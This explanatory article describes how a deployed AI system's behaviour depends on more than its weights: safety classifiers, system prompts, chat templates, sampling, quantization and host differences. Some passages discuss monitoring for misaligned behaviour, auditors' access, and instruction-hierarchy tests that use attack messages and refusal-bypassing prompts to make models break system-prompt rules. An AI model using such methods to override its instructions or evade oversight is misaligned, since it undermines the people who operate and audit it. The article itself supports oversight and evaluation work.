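# Why AI model weights alone do not show how a deployed AI system behaves

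## What are model weights, and what else does an AI system need to answer a request?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires during training. A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, typically has billions of them. The weights and the model's architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, together determine how the model continues any text it receives. Because the weights hold nearly everything the model learned, regulators, government testing bodies and outside auditors (overseers, for short) have reason to want them.

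People use model weights only as part of a deployed system, which is everything involved in turning a request into a response: the model, instructions that the company adds to the conversation, filters, search tools and the software that picks each word. A company can change most of these parts without changing the weights.

### From numbers to words

A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and a weight is the strength of one connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Whenever the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then on examples and ratings of good answers (post-training). Both stages change the same weights, a point Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models*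 to correct the common picture of post-training as a detachable filter over a neutral core. The weights stay fixed after training, so a conversation with the chatbot does not change them.

Model weights are stored on disk as large tables of numbers. The architecture, which for most current models is the transformer, specifies which table multiplies what and in which order. Text reaches the model as a list of tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Each token's number selects one row of an embedding table, and the values in that row represent the token. These values then go through many layers. In each layer, an "attention" step mixes in information from earlier tokens, giving more influence to the more relevant ones, and a second step transforms the result at each position. A final table turns the values at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

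The scores become probabilities through a standard formula, the softmax. If $s$ is the sequence of tokens so far, $\theta$ the weights, and $z_v$ the score of token $v$, then

$$p_\theta(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where $u$ runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. That is all a single run of the model (a forward pass) produces: a list of probabilities for the next token. Something else has to choose.

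### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chat app whether tomorrow's 9:40 train to Leeds is running. Most of the details below come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and publicly documents many of the steps in answering such a request.

A safety classifier, a separate model or rule that looks for dangerous requests, may check the question first. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. They also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's apps normally send a flagged request to one of the company's Opus models and label the switch, so different weights can produce the answer before the requested model has processed anything. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own products,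 with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. For a while, the strictness of the check could therefore depend on where a customer used the same model.

Next, software assembles the text that the model will continue, starting with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it periodically. These revisions do not apply to the API, the programming interface that other businesses use to access the model. For current models, the page gives one version, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. The train question needs a web search, so the model would answer it using a version that Anthropic does not publish there.

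The text may also include earlier messages and stored notes about the user. Lin distinguishes three things that people call a chatbot's "memory": what the weights encode, what the current text contains, and what the product stores elsewhere and adds to the text when needed. Having the weights gives access only to the first.

A chat template then turns all this into one continuous sequence, with markers showing which words come from the system, the user or the assistant. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives the example in its guide *Chat templates* of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers. With the wrong markers, Hugging Face warns, such models perform drastically worse. If the template leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.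 The template is not in the weights. According to AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*, customers who bring their own models to Amazon's cloud supply it as a small separate file or as an entry in the tokenizer's settings.

The tokenizer splits the sequence into tokens and replaces each with its number. The model uses each number to look up a row in its embedding table, so a tokenizer with different numbering would make the model look up the wrong rows and output nonsense.

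The serving software then uses the weights to run a forward pass and picks a token from the resulting probabilities, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the 67% token above would rise to 87%. The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the calculation for the next one.

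For the train question, the model's first output is probably a search request. The model can only produce text, so it writes the name of a tool and a query. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, detects that text, runs the search, adds the results to the sequence and starts the model again. The results depend on a website that neither the user nor the AI company controls. Developers can add further checks at this point. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using runs in the model's external deployment, and that this took significant computing power.

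Classifiers can also stop an answer partway. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens next if the customer has set up a second model to take over. When the answer is arriving word by word, the second model continues from the partial text, so one reply can contain the output of two sets of weights. When the customer has asked for the answer in one piece, the system discards the partial text and the second model starts over, so the choice of delivery option affects what the user reads. Later turns in the conversation may go straight to the second model for about an hour.

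Finally, the app displays the answer. Users can see a summary of the model's reasoning, but a classifier may block requests for the verbatim reasoning. The API response names the model that answered and lists each attempt. Operators may also keep logs, and Lin notes that they may use these logs for future training, which would be the only way this conversation could affect any model's weights.

| Step | Who controls it | What a change takes |
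|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The company running the service | Retraining or retuning a separate, usually smaller, model |
| System prompt | The developer in its own apps; the business customer on an API | Editing text |
| Chat template | Whoever packages or hosts the model | Editing a small file, at the risk of worse answers |
| Tokenizer | The developer, before training | In practice, retraining at least part of the model |
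| Forward pass | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights | More training, or direct editing of the weights |
| Sampling | The host, and often the API customer | One setting, which can differ for each request |
| Tools and results | The deployer chooses the tools; outsiders control much of what they return | A software change for the tools; nothing at all for the results |
| Output classifier | The company running the service | As for the input classifier |
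| Display | The product team, and partly the user | A software update or a user setting |
| Logging | The operator | A change of policy or storage settings |

### Weights fix a family, configuration picks a member

Call everything in the deployed system other than the weights, as it stands at a given moment, the configuration $c$. Write $x$ for the user's request and $y$ for the response. How likely each response is then depends on both:

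$$P(y \mid x;\ \theta, c)$$

For a plain chatbot with no tools and no filters it is possible to say exactly where each part enters. Let $a_c(x)$ be the token sequence that the system prompt, template and tokenizer build from the request, and let $q_c$ be the sampling rule. Then

$$P(y \mid x;\ \theta, c) = \prod_t q_c\big(y_t \mid p_\theta(\cdot \mid a_c(x),\, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The weights appear once, inside $p_\theta$. The configuration appears on both sides of them, shaping what goes in and choosing what comes out. Classifiers, tools and second models give it still more places to act.

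Someone who knows only $\theta$ therefore knows a family of possible behaviours, one for each configuration in some set $C$, but not which one users get. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, so the two shared one $\theta$ but had different values of $c$. The Fable 5 safeguards triggered on average in fewer than 5% of sessions, so an auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would rarely have noticed the difference, which was confined to the few topics that worried the company most. Anthropic has continued this arrangement, but its later description is less precise. The *Claude Platform release notes* for November 9, 2026 describe Mythos 5.2 as offering "the same capabilities" as Fable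 5.2 to verified organisations, which does not establish whether the two share their weights.

Configuration can extend what a model can do as well as restrict it. Lin cites a test in which adding retrieved documents to the prompt improved accuracy on factual questions by 32.6–49.0% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

If $C$ may contain anything, the family is so broad that the weights rule out almost no behavior. Any model can sit behind a filter that answers every request with a refusal, and any weak model can sit in a system that forwards hard questions to a strong one. The weights become informative once an overseer specifies which configurations are realistic, such as those in one company's products or those a thief with a copy of the file and a modest budget could build.

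### Where the model ends

Bengio and colleagues use OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, which processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, some larger and more capable than others, with software that processes content, searches the web and connects to other applications. An overseer's request for "the weights of ChatGPT" would therefore involve more than one set of weights.

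Most official documents distinguish models from systems less clearly. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, included 37 in their review, and went through more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions descend from documents of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Between 2019 and 2024, the OECD's concept of a model shifted from a representation of the outside world towards almost any function from inputs to outputs.

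Sun and colleagues propose a narrower definition for today's neural networks. They define a model as the trained parameters (the weights and a few similar trained numbers) plus their architecture, meaning the exact calculations needed to run them. The definition includes the architecture because the parameters alone cannot produce an output. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. Under their test, an element can belong to the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters.

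| Element | Part of the model? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Trained parameters |
| Attached adapter (a small add-on from later fine-tuning) | Yes | Trained, and of no use without the model it modifies |
| System prompt | No | Text, not parameters |
| Temperature | No | A setting |
| Retrieval database (documents the system can look up) | No | Data that the system consults while running |
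| Rule-based filter | No | Nothing in it comes from training |
| Trained filter | Disputed | It has trained parameters, but does a separate job |

Sun and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether filters belong to the model or the system. Their test allows that a trained filter may count as part of a model, but when they discuss regulation, they class output filters and guardrails as components of the system. Another of their rules may resolve this by treating trained parts as one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do that job separately. A safety classifier usually can run separately, so it is most naturally read as a second model inside the same system. An overseer who has only the main model's weights would therefore not have the classifier.

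Companies use the word "model" more loosely, which matters to anyone negotiating access to one. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI moved from a "Model Card" for GPT-3 to a "System Card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers product-level safety filtering. Sun and colleagues also leave some boundaries open, such as whether an agent's tools belong to the system and whether changing the calculations but not the weights makes a new model.

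Sun and colleagues treat training data as part of the model because it directly shapes the parameters, and they treat documents looked up at runtime as part of the system. This distinction helps decide who should answer for the data. However, the weights file does not contain the training data, so an overseer who receives the file still has to ask for the data separately.

### What an overseer can see and may want to know

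*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the weights and the intermediate values of the calculation, and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

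White-box access does not include the records, so these kinds of access do not form a simple ranking from weak to strong. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, white-box access allows every attack and every kind of internal analysis listed, but does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. An auditor can also have white-box access to the main model without any access to the rest of the system, such as the classifier in front of it.

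The access an overseer needs depends on what the overseer is trying to find out. An overseer may want to know the most a model could do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon once its safeguards fail. Querying the finished product is a poor way to learn this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that deployment guardrails can hide a model's full capabilities, and that limits on the number of queries may prevent statistically significant results. Access to the weights, or permission to fine-tune them, is very useful for this purpose.

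An overseer who instead wants to know what users get will learn more from querying the system than from examining its weights. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but "guaranteed" is too strong if the auditor and the users access the system in different ways. For example, a test of Claude through the API would not include the system prompt of the Claude apps, and by default it would show a refusal where an app user gets an answer from another model.

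The overseer may instead ask why the system behaves as it does, which neither the weights nor the outputs are likely to explain alone. Casper and colleagues note that black-box testing does not let an auditor study a filter separately from the rest of the system. A refusal could therefore come from either. Records of data and methods let auditors trace a problem back to the developer's decisions.

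In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part as enough to judge the whole. Inferring a product's behaviour from its weights alone would be such an error. Brundage and colleagues add that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop holding. For a finding about what users get, the assumptions describe $c$: the versions of the prompt and the classifiers, the sampling settings, the tools, and the route by which the auditor reached the system.

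## Can the same weights behave differently on different serving software?

The same weights can sometimes behave very differently on different serving software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular serving programs and a sixth used as a reference. They kept the prompts, chips and number format the same, and had every program always choose the highest-scoring token. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.47% of a set of school maths problems on the reference program but only 61.87% on Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers. The weights were the same, so the difference had to come from the serving software.

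### Preparing the text

Part of that gap came from a single token. Ollama adds a beginning-of-text token to the start of the prompt, even when the user has already applied the model's template and told Ollama not to change the prompt. The model then presumably receives the token twice. Removing the extra token raised the DeepSeek model's score by 7.35 percentage points and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 8.34. The score of Qwen3 4B, whose template has no such token, did not change.

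A missing chat template does more damage. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested two community copies of a coding model whose files contained no chat template, so the serving program used a generic one. In a short test, 28 of 30 answers continued into invented turns of conversation. On 164 programming tasks, the two copies solved 16 and 18 with the generic template, compared with 98 and 101 with the model's own.

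Tokenizer faults are harder to diagnose, because a slightly wrong tokenizer may split only some of the text in unusual places. Patodiya found 26 files in Ollama's official library that lacked the label specifying how to split text before tokenizing it. Twelve of them were versions of one small coding model, deepseek-coder-1.3B. For these, 6 to 8% of the prompt tokens differed, mostly in indentation and spacing, which carry meaning in Python. Even the unquantized version solved only 16 of the 164 tasks (about 10%), while the model's developers report 65.2% on a more lenient version of the test with their own prompt. But the other 14 files without the label worked, so Patodiya is not confident that the tokenizer was to blame.

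The best-documented template failure involves Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and vLLM, a widely used serving program. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes sending the model about 4,000 test requests, many of them requiring a tool call. Moonshot's own service had returned 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while the published weights running on vLLM returned 218 valid calls.

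Most of the failures came from a missing marker for the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code explicitly declares, and Kimi's code did not declare the option that adds this marker. vLLM dropped the option without an error message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template printed into the prompt as literal text. Finally, vLLM discarded some usable calls because their labels had the wrong form, such as "search:2" where Kimi's rules require "functions.search:2". The model tended to copy such labels from earlier messages. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model reads them.

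After the repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (vLLM reports both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid because the model sometimes called tools that were not listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which allows only tokens that match the listed tools. Moonshot's perfect record is therefore partly due to software that does not come with the weights.

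### Picking the next token

Suppose the three most likely tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5. Serving software divides each score by the temperature, then uses the softmax formula to turn the results into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the scores stay the same and the probabilities are about 49%, 40% and 11%. At 0.2, the scores become 10, 9 and 2.5, and the probabilities become about 73%, 27% and 0.04%. The third token would come up about once in nine draws at a temperature of 1 and about once in 2,500 at 0.2. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the top token.

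Other settings remove tokens or lower their probabilities. With "top-p" at 0.8, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 80%. In the example at temperature 1, the top two tokens already total 89%, so the software discards the third, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 55% and 45%.

By default, Ollama applies a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The usual method divides a positive score by the penalty, so a repeated token with a score of 2.0 drops to about 1.82 and loses nearly all of its lead over the token at 1.8. Working through a maths problem means repeating the same numbers, which probably explains why this default lowered scores so much in Pape and colleagues' tests. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points but Llama's by only 1.67. DeepSeek's gains from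 this change and from removing the stray token cannot simply be added together, because their sum exceeds the whole gap between Ollama and the reference program.

Wrong settings of this kind are common. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes "a significant portion" of these cases to misused decoding settings, without giving a percentage. In response, Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for reasoning in its own API, but this did not help people running the weights elsewhere.

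### Rounding the weights

Quantization saves memory by restricting each weight to a small set of values. If the permitted values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Four bits can distinguish 16 values and two bits only four, so programs usually divide the weights into small blocks and choose a suitable spacing for each. The quantized weights differ from the ones the developer trained, even if the host sells the model under the same name, so an overseer with the original file may not have the weights the host is running.

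Patodiya tested how often this goes badly wrong, using every file in Ollama's official library that could write code, came from one of 15 chosen model lines and was no larger than 8 GB. Of these 305 files, 291 were quantized. Patodiya tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then tested those that did far worse than high-precision versions of the same model on the full set of 164.

Seven files (2.3%) did not work. Six solved none of the 164 tasks and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights. The library has 48 such files. The seven did not crash. One, asked for a one-line function, wrote a fluent introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what it should do, but left out the rest of the function.

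Patodiya then quantized the original weights for five of these files again and got exactly the same numbers, which rules out corruption. The files had been made without calibration, in which the software runs sample text through the model to find which weights matter most and rounds those more carefully. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, calibration raised three of the four broken versions from zero tasks to between 76 and 113. A smaller model from the same family still worked after the same uncalibrated procedure, so nobody could have predicted the failure from the procedure alone. Ollama still offered the five files, unchanged, in October 2026.

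Milder quantization does less harm, but average scores make it look gentler than it is. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied two of Cloudflare's models that pick one option from a fixed list, for example to sort a bank customer's question. They compared quantized versions with the original on 31,275 questions. For the larger model, Clef, the answers changed as follows:

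| Version of Clef | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The first 4-bit version has almost the same accuracy as the original, but it gave a different answer to one question in 31. Some of these changes come from the serving program, which altered about 155 answers by itself. Most of the changes are on questions where the original already had low confidence, which is more reassuring for someone choosing a model than for a customer whose case was a close call.

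Even the label on a quantized file is a poor guide to how the model will behave. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares how two suppliers' versions of the same small Llama model define words. Before any heavy quantization, only 63 of 429 definitions were identical.

### Rounding during the calculation

Computers also round while they calculate, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each result is rounded back down. If they are added to each other first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078.

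Errors of this size matter when two tokens are nearly tied. If one scores 2.000 and the other 1.998, an error of 0.004 can raise the second to 2.002 and reverse the choice. Everything after the new token may then differ. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Pape and colleagues also found exact ties. The reference program settles these by taking the token with the lower ID number, while a program called LMDeploy takes whichever token its parallel calculation happens to return.

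The order of additions depends on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and how many requests the server handles together. Yuan and colleagues varied all three, giving 12 set-ups, and ran four models on them, always picking the most likely token. On the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, the DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. The competition has only 30 questions, so nine points is about three questions. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

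A server processes several users' requests at once to use its chips efficiently, so one user's answer can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) explains that batch size changes how the chip splits its sums. The AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, according to zhu-weijie's summary in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). All 1,000 answers were identical when the company used routines that calculate in the same order for every batch size. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that varying load is the main reason hosted models answer inconsistently, on ordinary processors as well as on AI chips.

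### Buying the same model from different companies

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored differently on different commercial hosts. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran the 2025 AIME 32 times through each of 11 hosts, requesting "high" reasoning effort each time. Willison (2025) reproduces the median scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Parasail 90.0%, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. CompactifAI came last with 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed models, so it was probably not running the same weights.

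Azure scored low because it was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this, and by August 20 both Azure and Groq had risen to 93.3%. Amazon then scored 80.0%, and Google, new to the comparison, scored 83.3%. OpenAI has since published a test that hosts can use to check whether they have set the model up correctly.

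In a later comparison of the same model, *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 hosted versions and found that the six sold as 8-bit or "turbo" scored 9.0 points lower on the 2025 AIME, on average, than the other 13. However, the paper gives the largest gap between versions as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, and its best score is 51.0%, far below the 93.3% that several hosts had reached a year earlier. It is plausible that the 8-bit and "turbo" versions score lower, but the numbers need confirming.

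Moonshot AI went further than OpenAI and built a public test for anyone who hosts its models. It had found that the quality of Kimi K2 varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*). The test originally focused on tool calls. It replays a fixed set of conversations and, according to EvalScope's documentation, compares the host's decisions to call a tool with those of Moonshot's own service.

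The current version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, has six parts. The host must first show that it enforces the right settings. The other five parts are a quick test of reading text in images, a harder test of image processing, the 2025 AIME, a tool-calling test and a full programming test. Moonshot chose the AIME because its long answers expose quantization damage and memory faults that short benchmarks miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

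Moonshot is vaguer about provider results. It reports a "stark contrast" between its own API and a third party's on one benchmark, and says that tests of various hosts showed the problem was widespread, but its announcement gives no figures for either claim. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers. The vLLM case supports Moonshot's general complaint with numbers and with causes that others can check.

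Hosts differ in more than the quality of their answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied records from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that listed 29 hosts of open-weight models. Prices mostly stayed within 5% of the developer's own, but hosts varied considerably in speed, the longest text they would accept and how they handled errors. The share of unusually slow responses ranged from under 0.3% at some hosts to nearly 5% at others. Some hosts reported a failed request as a success with an empty reply, which a customer's software cannot distinguish from an empty answer.

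Li and colleagues did not compare the quality of the answers. They also caution that a model's name does not prove which weights a host is running. Checking that takes statistical tests. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which profits from steering customers between hosts.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Developers can also get this wrong with their own models. In August and early September 2025, Claude users complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and intends users not to notice which one they get. Its September 17 postmortem, summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), traced the complaints to three separate faults.

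On August 5, Anthropic's systems began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, according to snowan's notes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. A change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one message had gone to the wrong server, the next ones tended to follow, so the bad answers clustered on particular users. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests made through Google's cloud were affected, according to an unofficial digest, *a postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

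On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers with Google chips. An optimization on those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious errors. The problem affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect versions of Claude sold through other companies' clouds.

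The third fault lay in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. Before picking a token, Anthropic's program selected the highest-scoring candidates with a fast, approximate method. A code change triggered a hidden compiler bug that sometimes made this method return the wrong candidates. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, reports that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the selection step, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

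Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and it tried out changes on small groups of servers first. These checks missed the faults, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", as Anthropic wrote (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). A benchmark that marks only the final answer misses a wrong word that the model corrects a line later. The low rates must also have made detection harder. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a 200-question test sends fewer than two there on average. Users' reports were confusing too, because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic's privacy rules kept its engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The company promised to make its tests more sensitive and run them in more places.

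None of the three faults involved the weights, so an auditor who compared the weight files from July and September would have found nothing wrong. Checking the weights would also not have explained a later wave of complaints in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes those complaints to changes in the company's products and reports that the serving layer was unaffected.

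### How much do the differences matter?

The objection that these differences are mostly accidents, and that competent hosts get nearly the same results, is largely right. The biggest gaps nearly always come from fixable mistakes. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the four programs that added no stray token to the DeepSeek model's prompts scored between 78.24% and 78.47% on the maths problems. The three Qwen models varied by less than half a point across all the programs. Patodiya's test found 271 of the 305 files healthy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports that a common 4-bit method left answers equivalent to the full model's, within the margin set for the test.

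But such mistakes affect users until somebody fixes them, which took Anthropic about a month. The weights don't show whether a host has made one. Published scores are not much help either. Among 2,257 research papers that used locally run models and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the serving program.

The text can also change a lot when the score changes only a little. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the routine that carries out the attention step, within a single serving program, altered the output on 39 to 55% of prompts. Most of these changes are presumably harmless rewording. The changes hardly matter to an overseer who wants to know how accurate a system is on average, but they matter a great deal to one trying to reconstruct why the system gave a particular answer to a particular person, because running the same weights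 again may not reproduce that answer.

Differences between runs can be random or systematic. Random variation has no consistent direction, so it largely cancels out over many runs. A systematic change, such as one caused by a repetition penalty or a missing template, shifts the average, and more runs only measure that shift more precisely. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured both kinds of change on 2,400 questions. Restarting the same server with the same settings changed between 0 and 22 answers, depending on the program and the version of the model. Quantization to 8 bits changed 21 to 51 answers, and quantization to 4 bits changed 84 to 139. The damage from 4-bit quantization is therefore clearly real, but the smallest change from 8-bit quantization is hard to distinguish from the largest change from a restart.

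Repeating a test on one machine can be falsely reassuring. Pape and colleagues ran every test 12 times. On a set of 198 hard science questions, Qwen3 4B got exactly the same score each time on most programs, but the scores ranged from about 34.8% to 38.9% between programs, a difference of eight questions. Each program was repeating its own rounding errors. To find out how much a result depends on these errors, an auditor also has to change the chip, the batch size or the program.

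Long chains of reasoning are affected more than short answers, because one changed token early on can redirect everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues' 9.15-point spread came from a reasoning model. The spread on the same competition was 1.71 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that answers without long reasoning. The effect also depends on the kind of problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument*, 3-bit quantization lowered scores by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 on maths problems with many steps. Serving software can also change how well a model resists misuse. When Pape and colleagues attacked the DeepSeek model with prompts designed to get round its refusals, its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs.

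Tool calling is probably the most fragile of all. A person can read past a misplaced bracket or an odd label, but the program that receives a tool call may reject it, as vLLM did with Kimi's. Agents make many calls in a row. If 1% of calls fail independently, a job that needs 50 of them has about a 40% chance of at least one failure, though the scaffold may detect it and retry.

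## How much can a system prompt or a product setting change?

A few words in a system prompt, or one changed setting, can alter how a product behaves for all its users within hours. The best-documented cases of such changes going wrong come from Anthropic in 2026 and Elon Musk's xAI in 2025.

### How a system prompt acts on a model

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each new message is sent with the system prompt, tool definitions, a file of project instructions, the conversation so far and any files in use, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. The chat template's markers label the system prompt but do not force the model to obey it. The model gives the system prompt priority because its developer trained it to.

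OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the intended behaviour: every instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level should win a conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's rule exactly. Messages rank in the order system, developer, user, tool. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible responses, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of the $i$-th source in that order. Then

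$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response lies in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message requires English and the user asks for a short answer. The model can do both by giving a short answer in English. If the user asks for Spanish instead, the instructions conflict, so the model should ignore the user's request and answer in English.

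Real models don't always follow this rule. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on such conflicts. A second model wrote messages designed to make it break a higher-ranking instruction, and a short program checked whether it had. After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The same system prompt can therefore be much harder to override with one set of weights than with another.

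The differences between companies' models are larger still. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on requests that conflicted with the system prompt. For example, the prompt might forbid the word "example" and the user might ask for a couple of examples. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4%. They followed limits on topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. On a shared set of direct requests, adding clauses that reinforced the rule, such as an order to ignore attempts to override it, raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%. McCauley and colleagues work for a company that sells AI security, so they have an interest in finding weaknesses, but the models rarely failed on the non-conflicting requests used as a check.

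### More refusals or better judgement?

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that adding a line about refusing dangerous requests to a system prompt mostly makes a model refuse more, though the developer may want it to judge requests better. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each in a vague, an explicit and a very explicit version.

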